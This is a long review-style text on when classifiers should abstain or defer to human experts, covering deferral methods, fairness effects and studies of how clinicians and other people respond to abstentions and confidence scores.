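Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, use a statistical test to decide when models disagree too much for the system to answer. They train several models that differ only in arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, and count the votes for each category. The system answers only if coin tosses could not plausibly produce such a large winning margin. With ten models and the common 5% significance level, it answers on a vote of 9 to 1 but abstains on 8 to 2. On seven datasets, systems of ten models never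 contradicted one another when they answered, and in most cases they abstained on 1% to 5% of the data.

A simple majority vote would not achieve this. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) points out that a category winning by a single vote could lose if the developer trained two more models.

In medical imaging, the amount of disagreement between models can vary widely. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 1,500 networks on five kinds of image, in sets of 50. The networks in each set differed only in the initial weights of the last layer. The share of images on which all 50 did not agree ranged from 1.2% for one network design on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasound. The small ultrasound training set, with only 546 images, probably contributed to the higher figure.

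Lockfisch and colleagues then had groups of two, five or ten models answer only if every model in the group agreed. This made the answers more accurate, and in most cases two such groups contradicted each other less often than two single models did. On the ultrasound images, some groups became less consistent. On chest X-rays, the models made some of the same mistakes, which the rule could not catch.

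Requiring unanimity also makes the answer rate depend on how many models the developer trains. Suppose each model independently has a 95% chance of giving the usual label for a particular patient. Two models will agree about 90% of the time, but ten will all agree only about 60%. The statistical test avoids this by allowing some disagreement when there are enough models.

Balsubramani describes a theoretical result about how often a program may have to abstain to avoid every error. The program starts with a million possible models, one of which is always right. It answers only when all the models that fit the past cases agree, so it never makes a mistake. Whenever it abstains, it learns the true answer and discards at least one model, so it may abstain up to 999,999 times. A variant that allows one mistake abstains at most 2,000 times, and one that allows two mistakes abstains at most 300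 times. In practice, the developer's list of models may not contain a perfect one, and then even unanimous answers can be wrong.

Disagreement between models can also show which question to ask a person. *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) studies classifiers that first predict recognizable features of an image and then use them to choose a category. If the system is unsure, an expert can confirm a feature instead of taking over the whole case. On images of beavers, a system that compared several good models answered more cases with fewer questions than one that estimated uncertainty from a single model.

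*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) bases abstention on observed outcomes instead of models' confidence. The classifier abstains for a subgroup if the data rule out both possible answers. For example, if 45 of 100 similar women had cancer, the data rule out both labelling them all "malignant" and labelling them all "benign". This avoids withholding answers from a group merely because it is small. But three or four past cases can seldom rule out either answer, so a small group may receive an answer although little is known about it.

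### Comparing the classifier with the person

Chow's rule assigns the same loss to every referral, but a referral is worth less when the doctor is often wrong than when she is nearly always right. If she is right with probability q and her time adds a loss of t, a referral has an expected loss of 1 − q + t. The classifier, which is right with probability p, should then answer when 1 − p ≤ 1 − q + t, which means p ≥ q − t. If t is 0.05, the threshold is 90% for a case she would get right 95% of the time, and 70% for a case she would get right 75% of the time.

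Learning to defer means training a system to make this comparison for each case. The simplest version ignores the time deferral takes and defers to the person if they are at least as likely to be right as the classifier. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) describes a version for classifiers already in use. It defers only if the classifier's expected loss exceeds the person's by more than a set amount.

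*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) explains a standard way to train a classifier that can defer to an expert. The network has one output for each category and an extra one for "defer". For each training case, the training procedure rewards a high score for the correct category, and rewards a high score for "defer" only if the expert got that case right. The system passes a new case to the expert if "defer" gets the highest score. The developer therefore needs records of what experts decided as well as the true outcomes.

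The method is most useful when people and classifiers are good at different cases. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a system for grading liver scarring. Radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis, the most advanced stage, while the model was better at diagnosing early scarring. Dividing the cases between them reduced the number that radiologists had to assess by 73.7% to 92.0%.

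An evaluation must count the person's errors as well. Konuk, Welch and colleagues show in *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation* that a common measure counts only the classifier's errors, so abstaining every time looks best. In the invented example above, suppose a doctor would make 25 errors on the 100 least confident cases, 20 on the next 100, 20 on the next 200, 12 on the next 200 and 20 on the remaining 400.

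| Cases referred | Classifier's errors | Doctor's errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 119 | 0 | 119 |
| 100 | 74 | 25 | 99 |
| 200 | 44 | 45 | 89 |
| 400 | 14 | 65 | 79 |
| 600 | 4 | 77 | 81 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 97 | 97 |

The classifier makes fewer errors as the hospital refers more cases to the doctor, but the combined number of errors by the classifier and the doctor is lowest at 400 referrals. On any further cases, the doctor would make more mistakes than the classifier.

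Konuk and colleagues found the same pattern with ovarian tumours like Anna's. They used 17,119 ultrasound images from 3,652 patients, and each examination had about 14 opinions from a pool of 66 doctors. The classifier decided the cases where its confidence was above a threshold, and a doctor's recorded opinion decided the rest. At the best threshold, this combination did better than either the doctors or the classifier alone. On images from scanner types not in the training data, its F1 score was about 4% higher than for either alone, and the doctors had 75% less work.

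The best answer rate depended heavily on how the system measured its confidence. At hospitals in the training data, the best rate was 60% with one method and 95% with another. At unfamiliar hospitals, doctors had to handle more cases, and Konuk and colleagues warn that a threshold chosen on familiar data may not suit a new site. They also compared systems at whichever threshold turned out best, which a hospital wouldn't know in advance. The study used opinions that doctors had already recorded, so it doesn't show how doctors would perform if they saw only the cases the classifier passed to them.

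A person's accuracy can also change during the day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. They therefore built a system that accounts for the time and the expert's recent record, and leaves more cases to the classifier as the expert tires.

In a simulation with chest X-rays, the system had an 84% chance of ranking a positive case above a negative one, compared with 79% for a system that ignored changes during the day. However, the radiologist was simulated, and the researchers exaggerated the fatigue to tell the methods apart. On real answers from three people who had labelled everyday photographs, accuracy rose by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, although the smallest gain could be due to chance.

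Such a system learns about the expert only from the cases it passes on. If it stops referring cases to a tired radiologist, it may not detect that she has recovered after lunch. Mou and colleagues suggest referring a case occasionally to check. They also warn that employers could use the records to monitor their staff.

### When staff time is limited

If a person is better than the classifier at everything, the simple version of learning to defer sends every case to that person. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that instead assigns cases in batches. It estimates how likely each expert is to be right about each case and looks for the assignment with the lowest expected cost of errors that doesn't exceed anyone's capacity. In simulations of fraud detection with nine artificial analysts, it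 reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% compared with other methods.

They also criticize training the classifier and the deferral rule together. Training then doesn't penalize the classifier's mistakes on cases that go to people, so the classifier can specialize in the cases it will keep. If half the staff are ill one day, it has to answer cases it never properly learned to handle.

The threshold can also vary with the length of the queue. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which a system should answer if its probability of being right is at least 1 − M/C, where C is the cost of an error and M is the full cost of one more referral, including the delay it causes for later cases. This is Chow's rule with d equal to M/C. Suppose an error costs 10. If the queue is empty and a referral costs 1, the system should answer when it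 is at least 90% likely to be right. If the queue is long and a referral costs 3, the threshold falls to 70%. A case with an 80% chance of a right answer would therefore go to an expert when the queue is empty but get an automatic answer when it is long.

Saketos and colleagues assume that the experts are always right, so their model doesn't account for mistakes by tired or rushed reviewers. Their main concern is that only expert review reveals the system's errors. If the system's initial estimate of its accuracy at some confidence level is too high, it stops referring those cases and the estimate is never corrected. They therefore start with a pessimistic estimate and raise it as reviews come in. In tests in which language models answered mathematics and medical exam questions, taking the queue into account mattered most when experts were slow.

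### Abstention can widen gaps between groups

Using one abstention threshold for everyone can help some groups much more than others. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested this on five datasets in which a misleading clue usually accompanies the right answer. One task was to find fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a tube, so a classifier can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It then tends to miss patients who have fluid but no tube, who may not have been diagnosed yet.

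Average accuracy rose in all five datasets as the classifiers abstained more, but results for the worst-off group varied. In a task about the logical relation between two sentences, answering only half the cases raised that group's accuracy from 65% to 75%. The next-worst group's accuracy rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them grew from 12 to 20 points. In a task about celebrities' hair colour, the worst-off group's accuracy fell as the classifier abstained more.

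Jones and colleagues explain this with the margin, the classifier's confidence counted as positive if the answer is right and negative if it is wrong. Abstention removes the cases with margins near zero and leaves the confident answers, both right and wrong. Suppose each group's margins follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and the classifier abstains on margins between −1 and 1.

| Average margin in the group | Accuracy without abstention | Answer rate | Accuracy among answers |
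|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 52% | 96% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 33% | 68% |
| −0.25 | 40% | 33% | 32% |

The first group gains 12 points and the second gains 8, although the second had more room to improve. In the third group, the classifier is wrong more than half the time, so its most confident answers are the least accurate. Raising the threshold further would lower that group's accuracy again.

Jones and colleagues found that abstention improved accuracy for every group when they first trained the classifier to be about equally accurate for all groups. Such training requires the developer to know which groups matter and to have group labels in the training data.

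Changing how the classifier measures confidence is a less reliable remedy. In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) tested three image classifiers with thresholds chosen to answer about 80% of cases. One test used pictures of land birds and water birds against land or water backgrounds. When confidence was measured by the gap between the two highest scores, a common method, the answer rate for the worst-served group was 13 to 22 percentage points below the overall rate. Using only the highest score reduced this shortfall to between 4 and 6 points but raised the overall error rate by about 2 points.

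On a second set of pictures, with 60 categories of object in six settings, the same change raised the error rate in the worst setting by 5 to 7 percentage points. Sahoo and colleagues also compared the new measure with the original measure plus random noise, which evens out the answer rates by making abstention more random. For one of the three classifiers, the new measure did no better than the original with noise added.

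Answer rates differ partly because classifiers tend to be less certain about groups with little training data, as *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) points out. Those groups are then referred more often, which may get them better decisions than everyone else if a specialist reviews their cases carefully, but leaves them with most of the delay if referred cases join a waiting list. Abstention can also make fair treatment possible. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* cites a proof by Schreuder and Chzhen that a classifier that has to answer every case can't always meet certain fairness criteria, such as equal error rates across groups.

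A low error rate for a group can mislead if the classifier answered only the group's easiest cases. Sahoo and colleagues therefore report each group's answer rate alongside its error rate, and omit the error rate for any group with fewer than 25 answers.

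## What do people do when the classifier abstains?

Konuk and colleagues estimated how well doctors and an abstaining classifier would do together, using opinions the doctors had recorded without seeing a classifier's outputs. Many evaluations of abstention work this way. Researchers collect the person's decisions and the classifier's outputs separately, then calculate how accurate the two would have been if the person had decided every case where the classifier abstained. This assumes that a doctor who knows the classifier has abstained makes the same decision she would have made if there were no classifier.

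*Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (Brown, Wrenn and colleagues, 2026) makes this assumption in a simulation of emergency care based on staff decisions recorded at two hospitals. A second model hid predictions that were likely to be wrong or uncertain, and the simulation then used the decision in the records. When a prediction was visible, the simulated clinicians followed fixed rules. They accepted every warning about a patient who was elderly, took several medicines, had at least five chronic conditions or arrived with a severe complaint. For other patients, they accepted 20% of warnings. They never accepted a prediction that a patient was less ill than they had thought.

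This arrangement did better than the staff alone where the model was more accurate than the staff. Brown and colleagues see such simulations as a cheap way to screen ideas before a trial. They say that hiding predictions from real clinicians would require more research into how it affects trust and decisions.

### Clinicians who saw part of the output

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption on 259 clinicians from hospitals in nine US states. The task was to treat patients with acute respiratory failure. Three conditions often cause it: pneumonia, which is treated with antibiotics; heart failure, treated with diuretics; and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), treated with steroids. A patient can have several of these conditions or none, so each case required three separate decisions.

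Each clinician read nine written cases from a set of 45 based on real patients. The first three came without AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see a model's score from 0 to 100 for each of the three conditions. The remaining 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of some of the scores. Before continuing, these 134 had to confirm that the message could appear whether or not the model predicted that the patient had the condition.

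The researchers used an oracle, a procedure that already knows the right answers, to choose which predictions to hide. This let them study how clinicians react to an abstention separately from how well a classifier chooses when to abstain. The oracle picked 28 of the model's 135 predictions (three for each patient). Only about 10% of those were correct, and the researchers included these few to imitate an imperfect abstention rule. Both groups saw the other 107 predictions, which were 91% accurate. No real classifier could pick out its own errors this well, so the study tested abstention under unusually favourable conditions.

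The table shows how clinicians did on the 28 mostly wrong predictions. "Missed" figures are shares of the conditions that patients had, and "needless" or "false" figures are shares of the conditions they didn't have.

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Missed treatments | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Needless treatments | 40% | 55% | 41% |
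| Correct diagnoses | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Missed diagnoses | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| False diagnoses | 28% | 44% | 21% |

Showing the wrong predictions led clinicians to give more needless treatments and to miss more necessary ones. Withholding them brought needless treatments back to the level without AI, but clinicians still missed 42% of necessary treatments, compared with 31% when they had no AI.

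Whether this counts against abstention depends on what the hospital does now. On these figures, a hospital that already shows every prediction would reduce needless treatment by hiding the bad ones, and would miss about as many necessary treatments as before. A hospital that uses no AI would miss more necessary treatments in such cases if it introduced an abstaining model. Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreating respiratory failure may do more harm than overtreating it.

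The estimates are imprecise. The rate of correct treatment decisions was 62% without AI (95% confidence interval 47% to 75%), 50% with the predictions shown (36% to 65%) and 55% with them withheld (40% to 69%). The analysis allows for differences between patients, conditions and clinicians, so it can detect a difference between two settings even when their intervals overlap. The fall from 62% to 50% and the rise in missed treatments from 31% to 42% were both statistically significant. The difference between 62% and 55% was not, but this doesn't prove that accuracy recovered fully. The researchers compared each setting only with the baseline without AI, so they didn't test whether 55% is really better than 50%. The cases without AI always came first, so practice or tiredness may have affected the comparison with them.

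Another reason for caution is that the researchers had named diagnostic accuracy, not treatment, as their main outcome before collecting data. By that measure, abstention worked almost as well as its designers would hope. Accuracy returned to 62%, one point below the baseline, and the rise in missed diagnoses from 39% to 46% was not statistically significant. Jabbour and colleagues reasonably emphasize treatment because it is what affects patients, but the evidence for undertreatment would be stronger if they had named treatment as the main outcome in advance.

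Clinicians who had used a decision support tool at work seemed less affected by abstentions. Among these 78 people, the share of missed treatments was 35% without AI and 37% when the model abstained. Among the 181 others, it rose from 30% to 43%. Experience with such tools may teach people what an abstention means. But the experienced clinicians were older and more often male, and fewer of them were nurse practitioners or physician assistants, who have shorter training than doctors. The study was too small to separate these explanations, and the researchers did not test the difference between the groups.

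Clinicians still used the scores they could see when the model abstained on other conditions. On the 107 mostly correct predictions, they made the right treatment decision 76% of the time without AI, 81% when the model never abstained and 83% when it sometimes did. Weighting the two sets of predictions by size gives a rough overall accuracy of 73% without AI, 75% with every prediction shown and 77% with abstention. So abstention could still give the highest overall accuracy, at least if an oracle decides when the model abstains.

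### Telling people that a model has deferred

An earlier experiment found that people did better when they knew the model had abstained. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) used photographs from the Serengeti, taken by cameras triggered by movement or heat. Most such pictures contain no animal, and a classifier can discard many of them. The researchers set their classifier to pass about 1% of pictures to a person, those with scores in a range where it was often wrong.

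They recruited 198 people online and showed each of them 80 pictures on which the classifier had abstained. Participants had to judge whether an animal was present. Each person saw 20 pictures with each of four kinds of message:

- no information about the classifier
- "AI model deferred"
- the classifier's prediction, such as "AI model predicts no animal present"
- both the deferral and the prediction

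The classifier had abstained on all 80 pictures, but the participants didn't know this. Any difference between the messages was therefore due to what people read, not to the difficulty of the pictures. The table shows the share of correct answers. The right-hand column is approximate because it is calculated from the paper's averages.

| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| Deferral not mentioned | 58.4% | about 56% |
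| Deferral mentioned | 61.9% | about 59% |

Telling people that the classifier had deferred improved accuracy by about 3 points, and showing them its prediction reduced accuracy by a little over 2. Bondi and colleagues suggest that the message about deferral led people to expect a hard picture and concentrate more. Recording how long people looked at each picture would have helped to check this, but the researchers did not do so.

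Showing the prediction did harm because people and the classifier tended to find the same pictures difficult. Without seeing the prediction, participants were right about 66% of the pictures the classifier got right, but only about 51% of those it got wrong. Many people already agreed with the classifier when it was right, so its prediction changed few answers on those pictures. More people disagreed with it when it was wrong, and the prediction could mislead them. Compared with no message, the prediction alone raised accuracy by 5.1 points on pictures the classifier got right and lowered it by 8.7 points on those it got wrong.

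These two numbers give a rough rule for when to show an uncertain prediction. If the prediction is right with probability p, showing it helps on average when 5.1p is greater than 8.7(1 − p), that is, when p is above 63%. Half of the predictions in the experiment were wrong by design. The classifier was right on 57.7% of all the pictures on which it abstained, which is still below 63%, so hiding its predictions would still have been better.

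The researchers doubt the same messages would help with other data, in other uses or for people with different expertise. Two specialists who knew the Serengeti pictures also did better when they saw the deferral message, though the details of their results differed.

### Hiding everything and hiding part

The two experiments seem to conflict, since the deferral message helped people look for animals but did not return clinicians to their usual rate of missed treatments. Jabbour and colleagues think the results may differ because of how much of the output was missing. People answer only one question about a Serengeti picture, so when the classifier hides its prediction, they have no prediction left to influence them. Clinicians answer three questions about a patient with respiratory failure, and they may still see the classifier's predictions for two of them when it withholds the third.

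Suppose the screen shows a breathless patient's scores as 85 for heart failure and 20 for COPD, and shows that the model defers on pneumonia. The clinician may give diuretics for heart failure and feel that she has explained the symptoms. Jabbour and colleagues call this availability bias, the tendency to judge something more likely because it comes to mind more easily. She may also take the missing score to mean that the model found no pneumonia, even though she earlier confirmed that it doesn't mean that. Either mistake would lead to missed treatments, but the study didn't test which one clinicians made.

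Reading an abstention as "no" can be a mistake. With the costs used earlier to set a range for abstaining, a classifier cleared patients whose estimated risk was below 5% and abstained when it was between 5% and 50%. So every patient it abstained on had a higher estimated risk than any patient it cleared. A doctor who treated the two groups alike would overlook the patients she most needed to think about.

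Other differences between the experiments could also explain the results. Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians written cases and compared abstention with a workflow that had no AI. Bondi and colleagues gave members of the public photographs and compared deferred pictures with and without a message. To isolate the effect of a partly hidden output, researchers would have to give the same people the same cases and vary only whether the model hides one score or all of them.

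### Does a classifier lose credibility by abstaining?

*Know What Not To Know* (Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people distrust a program that often has no answer. Participants read phrases that shoppers had written about either a laptop or a jacket they wanted, and had to say which product each phrase described. Twenty phrases were clear, and ten were ambiguous, such as "quality is most important to me no matter what brand".

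The researchers divided 108 people among three simulated programs. All three gave correct suggestions for the clear phrases. For the ambiguous ones, one gave correct suggestions, one abstained and one gave wrong suggestions. Participants then rated their program from 1 to 7.

| Program's behaviour on ambiguous phrases | Participants' accuracy on those phrases | Rated performance | Rated competence | Rated trustworthiness |
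|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct suggestions | 76% | 6.00 | 5.75 | 5.78 |
| Abstained | 69% | 5.89 | 5.58 | 5.72 |
| Wrong suggestions | 42% | 5.75 | 5.75 | 5.88 |

Neither abstaining on a third of the phrases nor being wrong on a third of them significantly lowered a program's credibility ratings. Participants received no feedback and had little chance of noticing errors on ambiguous phrases. About half of those who received suggestions on every phrase said that the suggestions had not influenced them (47% with correct ones and 56% with wrong ones), although their accuracy suggests otherwise. High ratings are therefore weak evidence that a program deserves trust. With only about 36 people in each group, the study could also have missed a small loss of credibility.

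Compared with abstention, wrong suggestions lowered accuracy by 27 points and correct ones raised it by 7. If people reacted the same way to a mixture of right and wrong suggestions, showing one for an ambiguous phrase would help only if it had more than a 79% chance of being right, a higher threshold than the same calculation gave for the animal pictures. Papenmeier and colleagues did not include a group without any program, so we can't tell from their results whether people who saw an abstention decided as they would have alone.

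Ratings are also an indirect measure of trust, because people can call a program trustworthy and still ignore it. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, measured whether people followed the advice they received. In their experiment, 1,096 online workers predicted how likely defendants were to break the terms of their pretrial release. Each worker entered a prediction first, and some then saw an algorithm's estimate and could change their answer.

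People who received advice in every case fully adopted it in 31% of the cases where it differed from their own prediction, compared with 68% for people who received advice in randomly chosen cases. In the second group, people who happened to receive advice less often followed it more. Noti and Chen call this a scarcity effect and suspect that people get used to constant advice, though their experiment did not isolate the cause.

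The random group followed advice more often than the group that always received it, but was no more accurate. Accuracy improved when a model trained on earlier data showed the estimate only when it was likely to be better than the person's own prediction. If a system abstains at the wrong times, the scarcity effect could do harm by making people more inclined to follow its wrong answers.

Selective advice also changed which errors people made. With the learned rule, participants rated 51% of the defendants who later broke their terms as low risk, compared with 42% when they always saw advice and 36% when they never did. False alarms fell to 23%, from 38% with constant advice and 53% with none. Participants entered their prediction first and could not change it when no advice appeared, so misreading an abstention as a "no", as clinicians in the hospital study may have done, can't directly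 explain the change in errors. The choice of when to advise probably mattered, because participants missed 38% of the defendants who broke their terms under a rule that used the true outcomes to show advice only when it was better than the participant's prediction.

The effect on trust may depend on how expert people believe they are. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues asked 455 people to make eight personal finance decisions. One group received written AI advice on all eight. The other saw "No advice available" on two decisions chosen at random from the third to the sixth. The researchers then measured how often people switched to the AI's recommendation in the last two decisions, when both groups received advice.

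The 115 people who rated their own financial skills highest followed the advice in 53.3% of decisions if they had experienced abstention and 38.2% if they had not. Among everyone else, the figures were 68.1% and 73.4%. The effect of abstention differed significantly between the more and less confident people, but the drop among the less confident was not significant on its own. People's actual accuracy did not predict how they reacted to abstention, so their opinion of their own skill seems to have mattered instead.

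Wolczynski and colleagues argue that confident people find it tiring to compare every piece of advice with their own judgement, and that abstention gives them a rest. These people reported less mental effort when the AI sometimes abstained (2.1 instead of 2.6 on a five-point scale). But the researchers' own analysis attributes only about 2 percentage points of extra acceptance to the lower effort, so most of the 15-point difference remains unexplained. The advice was also always sound and came as a written argument from a language model, so a doctor who sees a bare label that may be wrong could react differently.

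### Abstention in German breast screening

Radiologists in Germany have done routine breast cancer screening with a classifier that answers only when it is confident. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes the study, called PRAIM, which covered 461,818 women aged 50 to 69 screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read each woman's X-rays independently. If either found something suspicious, a group of radiologists discussed the case and decided whether to recall her for more tests.

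The software tagged 56.7% of the examinations "normal". It classed another 1.5% as highly suspicious, but it showed an alert only if the radiologist had first judged the examination clear. The remaining 42% or so received neither a tag nor an alert, so the answer rate was about 58%.

The researchers counted an examination in the AI group if at least one of the two radiologists had used the software. They estimate that radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in this group and 5.7 per 1,000 in the group without AI, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recalls were about the same, at 37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000.

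The alerts may account for most of the extra cancers detected. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. That is about 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group, close to the estimated gain of 1 per 1,000. Abstention may have helped by saving time and attention, but the study did not compare this software with a version that labelled every examination.

A missing "normal" tag was informative. In the AI group, radiologists found cancer in about 16 of every 1,000 women whose examination lacked the tag, compared with 0.13 of every 1,000 whose examination had it. They also spent longer on examinations without the tag. The median reading time was 16 seconds for examinations tagged "normal", 30 seconds for those with no label and 99 seconds for those with an alert. Radiologists may have concentrated more when the software added no label, but those examinations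 were also harder to read.

Missing tags also led some radiologists to switch software, which nobody had planned for. Radiologists could choose for each examination whether to use the AI software, and some read the "normal" examinations in it, then switched to their old program for the rest. The old program had better tools for examining suspicious images and made discussions with colleagues easier. As a result, examinations read without AI were more likely to involve cancer, for reasons unrelated to how well the radiologists were reading.

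The researchers therefore estimated, for each examination, the chance that radiologists would use the AI software, based on who the two readers were and whether the software had tagged the examination "normal". They gave the most weight to examinations where radiologists were about equally likely to use the software or not. This correction made a large difference. Before the correction, the AI group had 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women against 6.0 in the other group, and 44.5 recalls against 38.4.

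An observational study can show that a system works in busy clinics and that its use is associated with better detection. It can't rule out other causes as a randomized trial could, because the weighting corrects only for differences that the researchers measured. When they tested an imaginary intervention that should have had no effect, they found a difference of 0.8%. This is reassuring, but the interval runs from −9.9% to 11.6%, so a moderate bias is still possible. Several of the researchers also worked for Vara, which makes the software.

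The study also can't yet show how many cancers both the radiologists and the software missed, which will take two to three years of follow-up. The "normal" tag may have made some radiologists less watchful. Among examinations the software classified as normal, radiologists found 0.13 cancers per 1,000 in the AI group and 0.23 per 1,000 in the other group. These rates are based on only 20 and 25 cancers, so chance or differences between the groups could explain the gap. Much of the extra detection was of very early cancers that had not spread into surrounding tissue. Some of these would never have harmed the woman, so treating them would not help her.

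Eisemann and colleagues also estimated that if nobody read the examinations tagged "normal", detection would still be 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls would fall by 15%. The estimate uses the radiologists' recorded decisions on the other 43% of examinations, but radiologists might decide differently if they read only these harder examinations.

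## How do people use a probability or confidence score?

A classifier can show a score with every answer, instead of withholding the uncertain ones, and let the person decide how much weight to give each answer. Developers usually aim for calibrated scores, but calibration doesn't guarantee that people with their own evidence can make the best use of the scores.

### Combining a score with private evidence

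Suppose a doctor treats a patient if she thinks disease is more likely than not. She examines each patient before looking at the score, and notes whether her concern is low, medium or high. The table gives invented records for 600 patients. Each number shows how many patients out of 100 had the disease, and a dash means no patients had that combination.

| Doctor's concern | Score of 40% | Score of 50% | Score of 80% |
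|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | – | – |
| Medium | 20 | 80 | – |
| High | 80 | 20 | 80 |

The score is perfectly calibrated. The disease affects 120 of the 300 patients who score 40%, 100 of the 200 who score 50%, and 80 of the 100 who score 80%. The doctor's concern is also informative, since the disease rate is 20% at low concern, 50% at medium and 60% at high.

An ideal user would use the rate of illness among patients with the same score and the same level of concern, rather than either average. She would treat only the three groups in which 80 of 100 patients are ill, and she would be right about 480 of the 600 patients, or 80%. But this rule is strange because, among the patients who worry her most, she would treat those who score 40% or 80% but not those who score 50%.

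A doctor is unlikely to find that rule. If she treats a patient at one score, she will normally also treat a similar patient at a higher score, and she won't treat patients who worry her less while leaving those who worry her more untreated. The best rule that meets these conditions is to treat everyone of high concern, plus those of medium concern who score 50%. It gives the right decision for 420 patients, or 70%, compared with 60% if she uses only the score or only her own concern.

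The table follows a construction by Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*. They call a rule monotone if greater confidence, whether the person's or the classifier's, never turns a yes into a no. They prove that in some populations every monotone rule does worse than the best possible rule, even though the score is perfectly calibrated and the person's own confidence is a sound guide on average. A better model may not help, because the doctor's concern also depends on things that aren't among the classifier's inputs. The problem can remain even when the score is exactly the right probability given those inputs.

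Real records would rarely look as strange as this table, but a single reversal near the doctor's threshold is enough for the proof. Such a reversal could arise if, for example, a symptom that alarms doctors is usually harmless in patients with mid-range scores.

### Alignment between the person and the classifier

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call the missing property alignment. Let H be the person's confidence that the outcome is positive before she sees the score, B the classifier's score, and Y the outcome, which is 1 if positive. The score is perfectly aligned with her confidence if, whenever h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′,

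P(Y = 1 | H = h, B = b) ≤ P(Y = 1 | H = h′, B = b′).

Alignment requires that if the doctor and the classifier are both at least as confident about one group of patients as about another, the first group has at least as high a rate of disease. A looser version, α-alignment, allows the rate in the group with lower confidence to exceed the rate in the other by up to α, after excluding at most a share α/2 of the cases at each level of the doctor's confidence. In the table, the disease rate among high-concern patients falls from 80% to 20% as the classifier's score rises from 40% to 50%, a violation of 60 percentage points.

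If a score is α-aligned, some monotone rule comes within

α × [u(1,1) − u(0,1) + 1.5 × (u(0,0) − u(1,0))]

of the best possible average result. Here u(t,y) is the value of decision t (1 for treating, 0 for not) when the outcome is y. If every right decision is worth 1 and every wrong one 0, the limit is 2.5α, so an α of 0.02 costs at most 5 percentage points of accuracy. Perfect alignment costs nothing. The result limits the damage from misalignment but doesn't imply that misalignment always does damage. If the disease rate falls from 20% to 10% as the score rises, a doctor who treats only above 50% makes the same decision either way.

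The proposed remedy is to calibrate the score separately at each level of the person's confidence, a form of multicalibration. In the table, the score of 50% would become 80% for patients of medium concern and 20% for those of high concern. The doctor could then treat everyone above 50% and be right 80% of the time. But she would have to record her opinion first, and two doctors who disagreed about a patient would see different scores. The developer would also need past cases that include the doctors' initial opinions and the outcomes. Because the new score already reflects her opinion, the doctor would do best to follow it unless she knew something that her recorded level of concern didn't capture.

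Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez checked the theory against 15,063 existing predictions by 471 Americans. The tasks were to date paintings, detect sarcasm, recognize cities in photographs and guess whether someone earned more than $50,000. People gave their own confidence, saw a classifier's, and could then revise theirs. As the theory assumes, their final confidence in yes rose on average with the classifier's, whatever they had thought at first. People with advice ranked cases better than the classifier alone only in the city task, where alignment was nearly perfect.

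Four tasks provide only weak evidence because they differ in much more than alignment. The gap between people with advice and the classifier also didn't closely follow the degree of misalignment. The income task was the most misaligned, yet people with advice ranked a positive case above a negative one 79.9% of the time, almost equal to the classifier's 80.0%. On the better-aligned painting task, people with advice did so 82.0% of the time and the classifier 86.7%.

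### A card game that varied alignment

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-alignment influences the utility of AI-assisted decision making*, varied alignment within a single task. They recruited 703 people online for a card game. In each of 24 rounds, a player saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, stated how confident she was that a randomly picked card would be red, and guessed its colour. She then saw an AI's estimate of the probability of red and could change her guess. Each estimate appeared with two piles, one with a higher share of red cards than the estimate and one with a share lower by the same amount, so the AI was calibrated by design.

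Three groups of about 100 players had the same AI but saw different samples of cards:

- **Fair sample.** The 21 cards were a random draw from the pile. The largest violation of alignment was 6 percentage points.
- **Exaggerated sample.** If the pile was redder than the AI's estimate, the game showed extra red cards, and if it was less red, extra black ones. The largest violation was 10 points.
- **Misleading sample.** The game did the reverse, so players tended to become less confident in red exactly when the AI's estimate was too low. The largest violation was 20 points.

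A fourth group also saw misleading samples, but the researchers had used data from another 302 players to recalibrate the AI estimate for each level of players' confidence. The recalibration reduced the largest violation to 12 points.

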